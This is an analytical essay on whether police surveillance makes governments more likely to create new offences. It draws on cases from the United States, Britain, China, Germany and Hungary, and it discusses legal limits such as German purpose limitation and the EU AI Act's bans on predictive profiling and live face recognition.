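In September 2026, 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units analyse financial and other data to choose which drivers to stop. The Associated Press had described a related programme in November 2025. Software flagged cars whose routes looked suspicious, and agents sometimes asked local police to find a reason to pull the driver over, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The Supreme Court has allowed such stops since 1996, whatever the officer's real motive, provided that the driver broke a traffic rule, as almost every driver does on a long journey.

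Pasco County's deputies used long grass and missing mailbox numbers in much the same way. The driver learns about the air freshener but probably not about the bank data. The Border Patrol's parent agency told the Associated Press that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. The agency does not appear to have published how often these stops uncover a crime, so outsiders cannot compare its forecasts with chance the way The Markup did in Plainfield.

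The Intercept, an American news site, reported in June 2026 that police in Philadelphia had monitored online posts against AI data centres. Jindia and Benavidez write that the federal government had labelled opponents of data centres "anti-technology extremists" earlier that year. Legislators never vote on risk labels of this kind. Police have reason to look for threats to burn down a building, but a search for opposition to data centres will mostly return posts by residents who are worried about noise and electricity bills and have committed no offence.

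### Palestine Action

British ministers have the power that the American president lacks. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the home secretary can ban an organisation that she believes is concerned in terrorism, subject to a vote in Parliament. The act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause. Once a ban takes effect, belonging to the group or inviting support for it carries up to 14 years in prison. Displaying a placard that suggests support carries up to six months. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to express support for a banned group while reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it.

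Members of Palestine Action broke into arms companies' premises and damaged equipment. In June 2025 activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes, and the ban followed in July. According to *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026), the Home Office argues that the group's actions were escalating, and points in particular to a 2024 raid on the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. Breaking into a military base was already a crime, but the ban also made it a crime to support the group in public. Placards supporting it became illegal on 5 July, although Parliament had passed no new offence.

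Police made more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group between the ban and June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the 11 September 2001 attacks. Tobin puts the total by November at more than 4,000. Many of those arrested had sat in public squares holding placards, often intending to be arrested. These cases are strong evidence that a designation can widen the criminal law very quickly, but little evidence that surveillance helped to enforce it, because police did not need cameras or databases to find the people they arrested.

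The protesters also showed that there is a limit to how many cases can be prosecuted when everyone insists on a formal process. *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2026) reports that prosecutors had just over 700 cases ready to go ahead in June. That is about one for every five arrests. An arrest can have consequences even without a prosecution. Police can take fingerprints, photographs and DNA, and an arrest on suspicion of terrorism may count against someone who applies for certain jobs or visas.

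The courts have disagreed about the ban on Palestine Action. Three High Court judges ruled it unlawful in February 2026, though it stayed in force while the government appealed. On 15 June, five Court of Appeal judges overturned that ruling and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression (The Jewish Chronicle, *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules*, 2026). Huda Ammori, who co-founded the group, appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 November and deferred its verdict. She argues that only 1% of the group's activities could count as terrorism (The Jewish Chronicle, *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal*, 2026).

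The government can fairly reply that a group that commits terrorism in one of its hundred actions has still committed terrorism. Ammori's argument is stronger as an objection to the consequences, because the law makes no distinction between support for that action and support for the other 99. The American Supreme Court drew this distinction in the Smith Act cases. Green, a legal commentator, argues in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that the Court of Appeal's decision has combined an already broad law with broad ministerial powers.

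### New protest offences

Parliament has also created new offences. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced the common-law offence of public nuisance with a statutory one that carries up to ten years in prison, and let police restrict protests because of noise. The Public Order Act 2023 made it an offence to attach oneself to a person, an object or land in a way that could cause serious disruption, to dig a tunnel for a protest, or to interfere with major roads, railways and other key infrastructure. It also lets courts impose serious disruption prevention orders on people with earlier protest convictions. These orders can bar them from certain places or from meeting certain people, and require them to wear an electronic tag. Ministers argued that activists who blocked motorways had stopped ambulances and kept people from work, and that existing penalties did not deter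 the activists.

In 2023 ministers tried to widen police powers further by defining "serious disruption" as anything "more than minor". They did this by regulation after the House of Lords had rejected a similar change to the act itself. The High Court struck the regulation down in 2024, and the Court of Appeal agreed a year later. The next government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of concealing one's identity at a protest in a police-designated area. As in Hungary, this would make it harder to avoid the cameras lawfully.

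### Faces in the street

British police use live facial recognition more widely than any other European force whose practice is well documented. They usually run it from vans parked in busy streets. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it said it would raise the number to 50.

London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. That is about one error for every 300,000 faces, so the base rate problem that undermines most forecasts hardly arises here. Police arrested none of the ten people wrongly flagged, eight of whom were black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but they justify investigating it. The figures also exclude any errors police did not notice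 and any wanted people who walked past without an alert.

Searches of recorded images have a worse record. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software that police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At one setting, it wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had earlier responded to the bias by raising the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible suspect then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing.

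Most of the people on London's watchlists are wanted for existing crimes, and many of the arrests were for serious ones, but the software can search for people wanted for any offence. Someone who breaches a serious disruption prevention order, which is an offence, could go on a list, as could someone who misses a court date over a Palestine Action placard. South Wales Police had already used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest against an arms fair in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over who went on the list and where they used the cameras. Britain still has no act of Parliament specifically on police facial recognition, though the government began consulting on one in December 2025.

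### Predicting homicide

In April 2025 the civil-liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study called the "homicide prediction project", which officials later renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The prime minister's office had commissioned it under Rishi Sunak. Researchers used records from the probation service and Greater Manchester Police to see whether more data would improve forecasts of who would kill.

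The data-sharing agreement lists the age at which a person first appeared in police records as a victim, including of domestic violence, and health markers such as mental illness, addiction and self-harm, which officials expected to have "significant predictive power". Statewatch concluded that the study used information about people without convictions. The ministry denied this, saying it had used only data on people with at least one conviction, and only for research. The agreement is good evidence of what officials planned to share, but not conclusive evidence of what the researchers received.

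Even a good model would face the same difficulty as Chicago, because almost none of the people the model rated as high-risk would kill anyone. Probation officers already use risk scores when they advise on sentences and supervision, so better forecasts could change how the state treats someone without any new offence. They would also give officials a reason to keep the health records.

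## Does surveillance cause the law to widen, or serve laws that would come anyway?

The arrest of a metro protester in Moscow and the text messages to drivers in Tehran support the claim that surveillance makes offences easier to enforce, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes governments more likely to create them.

The American law professor Eugene Volokh explained how surveillance could cause the law to widen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses "slippery slope" for any case in which one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will take a second one, which some supporters of the first oppose. The first decision can do this just by making the second cheaper, even if nobody confuses the two or changes their mind about whether the second is right.

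Volokh's main example is gun registration. A government that wants to confiscate guns but doesn't know who owns them must search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will keep theirs. Once owners have registered, police can go straight to those who haven't handed in their guns. In the United States, a registry entry might also give a judge enough reason to issue a search warrant, which would remove a legal obstacle as well as a practical one. Some confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh accepts that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

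He then imagines a vote on street cameras. A fifth of the public wants no cameras at all. Another fifth wants cameras to catch robbers, but without face recognition or a permanent archive. The other 60% would like both additions. However, 30% of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system gets 42% of the vote and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later, once the cameras are up, someone proposes adding the rest at no extra cost and 60% vote for it, so the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

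A new infraction can pass in the same way. Suppose a parliament of 100 members considers a fine for joining an unregistered march. Forty members support it and 45 think it is wrong. The other 15 like the idea but vote against it, because police cannot identify people in a crowd and an unenforceable law would look foolish. The fine fails by 60 votes to 40. Parliament later pays for a face register to catch robbers, and many of the 45 vote for it. The 15 no longer have an objection, and the fine passes by 55 to 45, although no member has changed their view of marches.

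### When cheaper enforcement changes nothing

The example depends on the 15 doubters. If only 30 other members had supported the fine, it would have failed by 55 to 45 even with a perfect register. If 55 members had been willing to vote for an unenforceable fine, it would have passed without the register, which would then have affected the marchers but not the vote. Cheaper enforcement changes the outcome only when opinion is fairly evenly divided and enough supporters care whether the law will work. Many legislators don't care, and can pass a law to express disapproval and leave it unenforced, as many American states did for decades with laws against adultery.

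For cameras to lead to face recognition, people also have to change their preference once the money is spent. In another of Volokh's examples, 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want the full system with face recognition, and nobody cares about the cost. The 40% can vote with those who want the full system to install cameras, and with those who want none to block face recognition, so they get what they want.

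A constitutional right can also block the second step. In 2008 the US Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own guns. Volokh noted, when he reissued his article as *Slippery Slope June*, that this made confiscation unconstitutional, though a later court might overrule the five-to-four decision. The first step can also provoke resistance, for example if registration makes gun owners organise.

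Where one party controls parliament, as in Hungary in 2025, the doubters who matter are ministers and their advisers. They may care more about enforcement than ordinary members of parliament do, because they have to answer for a ban that thousands of people openly ignore.

Volokh also describes how an offence can come first and create demand for surveillance. Some voters would prefer marijuana to be legal, but want any ban strictly enforced because they think widespread lawbreaking leads people to lose respect for the law. In his example, any change needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban gets only 50% and fails. A mild ban passes with 60%, and 60% then vote to enforce it strictly. Only 50% would vote to make marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays. Iran's use of traffic cameras is closer to this example than to the gun register, because the headscarf rule came long before the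 cameras.

### The value of being able to break the law

Surveillance could also keep the law wider by preventing repeal. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, made this argument in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013). Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage that year, but its laws had banned sex between men until 2001. If police had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s, Marlinspike argues, hardly anyone in the state would have known a same-sex couple, and voters could not have learned from experience that such couples did no harm. He applies the same reasoning to marijuana, which Colorado and Washington had just legalised. In his view, free speech alone would not have led to legalisation, because people mostly want what they have seen or tried.

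The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) that a movement needs privacy at first, while people experiment and find each other, and publicity later, though he admits that the real history is more complicated. People in Minnesota could also learn from places that had already changed their laws, so voters in a state with a ban can still learn about what it forbids. Perfect enforcement everywhere would be a much greater obstacle to change than a ban in one state.

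Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lawmakers wrote many rules assuming police would catch only some offenders and let others off. If the fine for a minor traffic offence is $100 and police catch one offender in a hundred, each offence costs the driver $1 on average. If cameras catch everyone, each offence costs $100, so the law has become a hundred times harsher without any vote. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want some inefficiency to remain in the process whenever police automate part of it.

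One reply is that imperfect enforcement has rarely been fair. In 2013 the ACLU reported that black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates, so white users got most of the benefit of police inefficiency. Hartzog and colleagues concede that police discretion brings bias. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argues that automatic traffic enforcement could end many pretextual stops, such as those that Border Patrol agents asked officers to make over hanging air fresheners.

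Strict enforcement can also get a law repealed or struck down. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get rid of bad laws. The remaining American laws against sex between men ended partly because Houston police arrested two men in a private home in 1998. The men challenged the Texas law in court, and the Supreme Court struck down all such laws in 2003. If police fined every marijuana user, including the children of senators, the ban might not last long.

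Grant's advice works best when a law affects many people with influence. Convictions of homosexual men in Germany soared in the 1930s, but this created no pressure for repeal because the men were a small minority whose votes did not matter. Inefficient policing had been their main protection.

Perfect enforcement is also unlikely, because courts could not cope with it. Marlinspike's essay makes a second argument that fits real police forces better. If the state records everything and everyone breaks some rule, officials can choose whom to punish, as Pasco County's deputies did when they cited residents for long grass. Police would still have the discretion that produced the marijuana arrests, but the people they chose could no longer go unnoticed. The unfairness of selective enforcement is therefore a good reason to repeal the laws that police enforce selectively, rather than keep them and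 give police better records.

### Unrest, purchases and arrests in China

The best statistical evidence on whether surveillance or the wish for control comes first is from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a database of news events to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It then matched these by prefecture and quarter with police purchases of face recognition, drawn from almost three million government procurement contracts.

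Police bought more face recognition after unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By a rough conversion, 18 more incidents in a prefecture led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Most places never have close to 18 extra incidents in three months, so the effect of a typical protest is small. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and jumped just after it.

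Unrest and purchases might both have risen for another reason, such as economic growth, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. When the researchers looked only at unrest that such conditions predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The weather might still have affected purchases in some other way, so they checked that the result held after allowing for local income and government revenue.

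They also found that weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where police had already bought more face recognition. Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference. After buying the software, police forces hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk staff.

In this study, unrest led governments to buy surveillance tools, which then reduced unrest. That supports the view that governments acquire such tools because they already want control. But the purchases also changed what other governments could buy. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and companies with such contracts became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that would not have paid to develop face recognition can buy it from these companies, and may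 then be able to afford to enforce a ban it had considered impractical.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines what local governments did once they had surveillance tools. A dictator does not know who the radical opponents are, because people hide their views. The government therefore spends money on welfare and other public services for everyone, so that moderate critics do not join the radicals. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them is cheaper. Xu predicted that surveillance would increase arrests and reduce public spending.

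China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme of population databases, identity tracking, internet monitoring and later street cameras, reached counties at different times. Xu compared changes in counties that had completed the system with changes over the same period in counties without it. This difference-in-differences method removes fixed differences between counties and trends that affect them all. Counties with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture, and they arrested more political activists.

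The ministry may have given the system first to counties where it expected trouble, and arrests there might have risen anyway. Xu used several statistical adjustments to account for this and got consistent results, but it is hard for an outsider to measure how much trouble the ministry expected in each county. He also limits the theory to stable dictatorships that cannot rely on revenue from oil or other natural resources.

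All Chinese counties have the same national criminal law, so the additional arrests Xu found came from more enforcement of existing offences. For the same reason, comparing counties could not show whether surveillance changed the law itself. Where offences are already broad, officials may have little need for new ones.

### Who is left to object

Surveillance could also affect the law by discouraging activities that a government might later ban. Volokh notes that if registration is troublesome enough, fewer people will buy guns, and the smaller number of gun owners will have less power to stop confiscation. Likewise, if people stop attending a group's meetings for fear of being recorded, the group will have fewer people to defend it.

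The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested whether surveillance has this kind of chilling effect, in which it deters people from doing something lawful. In a 2016 article, he examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, taken from a list of terms that the US government monitored on social media. Monthly views had been rising and had reached about 3 million before June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about American internet surveillance. Two months later they were about 2.2 million, and they did not fully recover in the following year. Views of articles on less sensitive security topics fell much less.

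The timing and the comparison make surveillance a plausible cause. But news also drives interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised the number of views just before the leaks. Penney could not see who had stopped reading, or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere. The study also cannot show whether readers became less willing to defend anything in public.

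For *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu ran a survey experiment that gave more than 500 students at two Chinese universities different information about surveillance. He argues that digital surveillance and human informers both discourage people from taking part in civic life by making them fear punishment. Digital surveillance does less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy, because no neighbour or classmate has to do the spying. In the later version, *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (2023), he suggests that this may help to explain why digital surveillance has spread.

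People may resent digital control less partly because they know little about it. *Knowing Is Disturbing* describes another survey experiment in China, in which people who learned more about digital control became much less supportive of it, especially if they thought it was aimed at them. Survey responses from students and other adults are limited evidence of whether citizens would oppose a law, and Chinese citizens have few ways to do so. In a democracy, the same reaction might stop a second step. After Snowden's leaks, for example, the US Congress limited the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

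### Six systems in six countries

The Chinese studies cannot show whether democracies behave the same way. Sania and colleagues compared six systems across types of government: Flock's plate cameras in the United States, British face-recognition vans, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, Sfera in Moscow, and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam's city government built to detect welfare fraud.

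They traced each system through ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, testing and launch to oversight and current use. Their sources included procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations. At each stage they looked for features that helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or acting against people before they have done anything. They expected the features to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies.

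The features did not follow that pattern. Police in both kinds of country linked databases that other agencies had built for other purposes, and they could get round the safeguards. Flock's customers recorded vague reasons for searches, and Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services. Central control let officials in Moscow and Xinjiang avoid scrutiny. In the United States, responsibility was spread so widely among towns, police and a private company that it was hard to hold anyone to account.

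This is useful evidence against the assumption that a system is safe because a democracy bought it, but it does not show that the systems are equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues first identified the features that enable authoritarian practices, and left the features that might counteract them to future work. Those include courts that can order police to stop, so a comparison that omits courts will make London look more like Moscow than it is.

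According to Sania and colleagues, developers of Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck found during testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. Outside evaluators examined it, and the city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the study's six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. The researchers also chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they looked for harmful features in each. Six systems chosen in this way cannot show how often police technology leads to repression, and the study did not examine whether any of them led to a new offence.

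### The case that the law would widen anyway

Governments have carried out some of the worst repression in history with paper records. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police, working from card files and regional quotas, arrested about 1.5 million people and shot about 680,000. Germany widened section 175, and South Africa's parliament redefined communism, long before police had computers. In each case, leaders with a political aim changed the law and then used whatever records they had.

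Recent laws often have causes unrelated to surveillance. British ministers created new protest offences after activists blocked motorways, and police could easily arrest those activists because they had glued themselves to the road. Russia's Supreme Court could have declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, though no such organisation exists, even if the country had no surveillance cameras.

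Most police databases in democracies have not led to political offences. Scotland Yard has kept fingerprint files since 1901, and Britain opened its national DNA database in 1995. Many European countries register every resident's address. If such records pushed parliaments strongly towards banning parties or marches, there should be many more examples by now. The United States has one of the densest networks of licence-plate cameras in the world, yet President Trump's order on antifa created no new crime.

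The tools also solve serious crimes. In 2018 detectives in California identified Joseph DeAngelo, who later pleaded guilty to 13 murders, by comparing DNA from crime scenes with profiles that people had uploaded to a website to research their ancestors. This was a new use of the data, but few of the victims' families would have wanted the police to do without it. Volokh accepts that every government power carries some risk of leading to something worse and that societies have to take many of those risks. A parliament that always refused them would reject useful systems because of laws that might never be proposed.

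These are good reasons to reject the idea that surveillance inevitably widens the law, or that a state needs it for repression, but surveillance could still make widening more likely. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though most smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. Surveillance with paper files was also expensive. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million, roughly one for every 180 people. Few governments would pay for that, and democracies would find it hard to justify. Software might tempt governments that want somewhat more control but would never hire that many people to get it.

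The long, uneventful history of fingerprint files is also less reassuring than it looks, because police cannot use a fingerprint file, or until recently a register of photographs, to find out who attended a march. The fair comparison is with democracies whose police can easily search faces, journeys and messages, and police have had that ability for only a few years.

### What would settle it

A better test would compare American states, which write their own criminal law and acquired surveillance at different times. Researchers could record when police in each state gained statewide access to plate readers or face matching, and count the new offences its legislature created before and after. If surveillance encourages legislatures to create offences, the increase should be larger for offences the tools can detect, such as being near a pipeline or blocking a road, than for offences people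 commit at home without leaving records.

The main difficulty, as in the Chinese results, is that unrest leads police to buy surveillance and also leads legislators to restrict protest, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. Researchers would need states or cities that got the technology for reasons unrelated to unrest, and federal grants might provide such cases. Hartzog and colleagues describe Seattle officials debating whether to spend $1.6 million of federal money on cameras with face recognition. If the grant formula had nothing to do with local protests, researchers could compare cities just above and just below the funding threshold. But cities rarely write serious criminal offences, so this comparison would mostly reveal an effect on local ordinances.

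Government papers could provide more direct evidence. The clearest case would be an offence that ministers rejected because police could not enforce it, then revived after police acquired a system that made enforcement possible. Such papers may exist, since officials often estimate the cost of enforcing a bill, but governments tend to keep them closed for decades. Hungary may offer an earlier chance, because the ministers who drafted the march ban are no longer in office. If the new government releases the papers, they might show whether anyone asked the police, before the vote, how they would identify the marchers.

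## Which legal limits stop new offences from reaching existing data?

Legal rules about the offence, the data or the software may limit a government's use of existing records to enforce a new offence. Many are ordinary statutes, which the majority that creates the offence can also repeal. Others are in constitutions, treaties or European Union law, and removing them takes more votes, more time or the agreement of other countries.

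### Retroactive punishment

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights is worded almost identically to Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with more than 170 members. Both contain the principle of legality, which bars convictions for acts that were not offences under national or international law when they were committed. Both also forbid a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time, and both stay in force in an emergency. They make an exception for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by nations, which the drafters included to avoid casting doubt on the trials of Nazi war criminals.

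The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass *ex post facto* laws. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase read this ban as also covering laws that let courts convict on less evidence than was required when the offence took place. The Supreme Court relied on that reading in 2000 to overturn four convictions in Texas, where legislators had dropped a requirement that other evidence support a victim's testimony. But in 1898 the Court let Missouri apply a new statute, which admitted handwriting comparisons as evidence, to the trial for an earlier murder. A state could probably also use a new law on face matching to prove older crimes.

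All these rules depend on when the person acted, so they do not stop police from using an older record, such as a licence photograph in Hungary's face register, to identify someone who breaks a new law.

The rules also cover only punishment, so they did not help the former communists whom the United States deported in the 1950s or the Navalny supporters whom Russia kept off the ballot. Alaska put people on a public register of sex offenders for crimes they had committed before the register existed, and in 2003 six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that this was a civil measure rather than a punishment.

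European judges have been more willing to treat a measure as punishment even when the government does not call it that. In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison followed by preventive detention, which could then last no more than ten years. Parliament abolished the ten-year limit in 1998, and the authorities kept M. locked up after his ten years ended in 2001. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this in 2004 because it did not regard preventive detention as punishment. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was punishment, partly because M. was living in an ordinary prison under much the same conditions as other prisoners. In 2011 the Constitutional Court declared Germany's rules on preventive detention unconstitutional.

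M. had lost his liberty, but a watchlist entry, a home visit or a refused government job is much less likely to count as a penalty. Old records are also most useful for these measures, because officials don't have to prove anything to a criminal court.

### Speech, association and vague laws

Protections for speech and association can block the offence itself, whenever it was created. American law is particularly strict. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The European Convention lets states restrict speech and assembly where this is necessary in a democratic society, so judges have to weigh each ban, as the British Court of Appeal did when it upheld the ban on Palestine Action.

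These rights can also keep a state from obtaining records. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general demanded the names and addresses of all members of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, in the state. The NAACP refused, and a court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP in 1958 because members whose names had become public elsewhere had lost their jobs and received threats. The decision protects a list that the association holds, but it is less useful if police can reconstruct most of the list from number-plate cameras outside the meeting hall.

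People who object to records the state already holds find it harder to get a hearing. In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on lawful political meetings across the country. Some of the people it had watched sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case five to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The majority held that people cannot sue merely because such records make them afraid to speak. They must show a more specific harm, and police may already have used the file by the time they can.

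Courts also strike down offences that are too vague. A 1992 Chicago ordinance let police order people to move on if they stood with a suspected gang member "with no apparent purpose". In three years officers gave more than 89,000 such orders and arrested more than 42,000 people for disobeying. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1999. But a parliament that wants to enforce an offence with software already has reason to define it precisely. For example, a ban on entering a particular square between noon and six o'clock is clear to the public and easy to turn into a search of phone records.

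### When police may use data for a new purpose

The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police handle personal data. Article 4 bars uses incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but lets police use it for another law-enforcement purpose if national or EU law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. A parliament can meet the first condition by passing an act, so necessity and proportionality are the main obstacles. For biometric data, such as face templates, the use must be strictly necessary.

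German constitutional law is more demanding. The Federal Constitutional Court set out the test in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016), on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to watch terrorism suspects covertly, and applied it to police databases in *Automated data analysis* (2023).

The first question is whether police are still using the data for its original purpose. They are if the same authority uses it for the same task, to protect the same interests or deal with the same offences. Police may then follow up old data as a lead without showing a new danger or suspicion. If the purpose has changed, they need a statute that allows the change, and data from intrusive surveillance must also meet two conditions. First, the constitution would have to permit police to collect the data again for the new purpose by equally intrusive methods, which the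 German judges call "hypothetical re-collection". Second, the data must give police a specific reason to investigate further in the individual case. For recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked computers, the judges also require an acute or at least identifiable danger.

Suppose BKA officers spend three months covertly following a terrorism suspect and photograph 40 people who meet him. A year later, local police want to use one of the photographs to identify someone who joined a banned march. Germany's federal assembly act, which some states still apply, treats joining a banned march as an infraction with a fine of up to about €500.

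- Local police are a different authority and are dealing with a different offence, so this is a change of purpose.
- The BKA's own statute allows a change of purpose only for "similarly serious offences" or similarly important interests. Joining a march is not one of them.
- Parliament could amend that statute, but the constitution would still not allow police to follow someone covertly for three months to collect a €500 fine. Surveillance that intrusive has to protect something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state.

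Local police therefore may not use the photograph, even though it would be an excellent lead.

The test offers much weaker protection if the picture comes from a driving licence, because the state obtained it openly and with little intrusion, and could reasonably ask for it again for a minor purpose. Most of the records that make mass identification possible, such as face registers and vehicle registers, are of this kind. A court could still object to matching every marcher's face, but it would have to rely on the rules for biometric data or on the effect of the search itself.

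The answer could also change if parliament declared the marchers' organisation terrorist and made attendance a form of support for it. On paper, the new offence would be about as serious as the original one. If the BKA's task was to prevent terrorism, officials could even argue that the purpose had not changed, because parliament had widened the definition of terrorism. Judges would have to decide whether the march really threatened lives or the state. The German test refers to constitutional standards, which gives them a basis for rejecting the label, but they would have to do so during what the government called a terrorist emergency.

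### What the German judges required of police software

The 2023 case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and search them for people who might commit serious crimes. Hesse had bought a platform from Palantir in 2017. Its police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The data included records of victims and witnesses, and lists of phones that had connected to particular masts.

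The Federal Constitutional Court held that purpose limitation might not be enough for such software, because judges had developed the principle when people did most of the linking of records and could link only so many. Software can combine individually harmless facts into a nearly full profile of a person. If it does, police may use it only when there is an identifiable danger to an interest such as life or liberty. Parliament can set a lower threshold only if it limits the data and methods by statute and excludes self-learning systems. The court considered forecasts about places less intrusive than scores for individuals.

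Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision on automated police data analysis void before police had used it. The court let Hesse keep its provision until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions, and Hesse rewrote the law that year and kept its analysis platform. The court did not settle whether either law respected purpose limitation, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail, but it did say that police must label data by origin to comply. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties group that supported the case, reported that the records had no such labels. Without them, an officer who finds a photograph in the system cannot tell whether it came from a driving licence or from three months of covert observation.

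The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) may protect the 40 people in the example better than either earlier ruling. Police must in principle delete data once they have closed the case for which they collected it, unless the data have given them a specific reason to investigate something else. If the terrorism case ended before the march, police should already have deleted the photographs. The judges also limited how long the BKA may keep basic details of people who have only been charged with an offence, because a prediction that someone will offend becomes less convincing over time if nothing new happens. They also found that the rule letting the BKA covertly watch a suspect's contacts was unconstitutional, because it applied even when police could not lawfully watch the suspect in the same way.

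### The AI Act's two police bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the result is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour or reliability. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

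The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a prohibited system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban probably also covers a tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score, an approach that resembles the early Chicago model. Forecasts about places fall outside the ban, unless police feed a neighbourhood's score into the profile of someone who lives there. Adding other information to a profile avoids the ban only if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful".

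A new offence changes what counts as a fact linked to crime. In May, attending a party's meetings is lawful, and software that used attendance to predict terrorism would be profiling. If parliament bans the party on 1 June, attending a meeting on 2 June becomes a verifiable fact linked to a crime, and police may use software to help assess the person who attended. The ban on predictive profiling also covers only predictions, so it does not stop police from using old records to find out who attended the meeting.

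Another gap is that the Commission excludes predictions of administrative offences from the ban, because it considers prosecuting them less intrusive. A government could therefore make marching an administrative offence and use software to predict who will march. This might not succeed, because EU judges decide for themselves whether an offence is criminal. They consider its nature and how severe the penalty can be, as well as its name in national law, so a €500 fine meant to deter protest might count as criminal. The Commission's *Guidelines* are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

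The AI Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for national security, but systems used for both national security and law enforcement must comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission has not explained where law enforcement ends and national security begins.

The ban on live face recognition, in Article 5(1)(h), also covers other live biometric identification at a distance. It has three exceptions, each of which applies only where the use is strictly necessary:

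- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and terrorism, if national law punishes the crime with at least four years in prison as a maximum.

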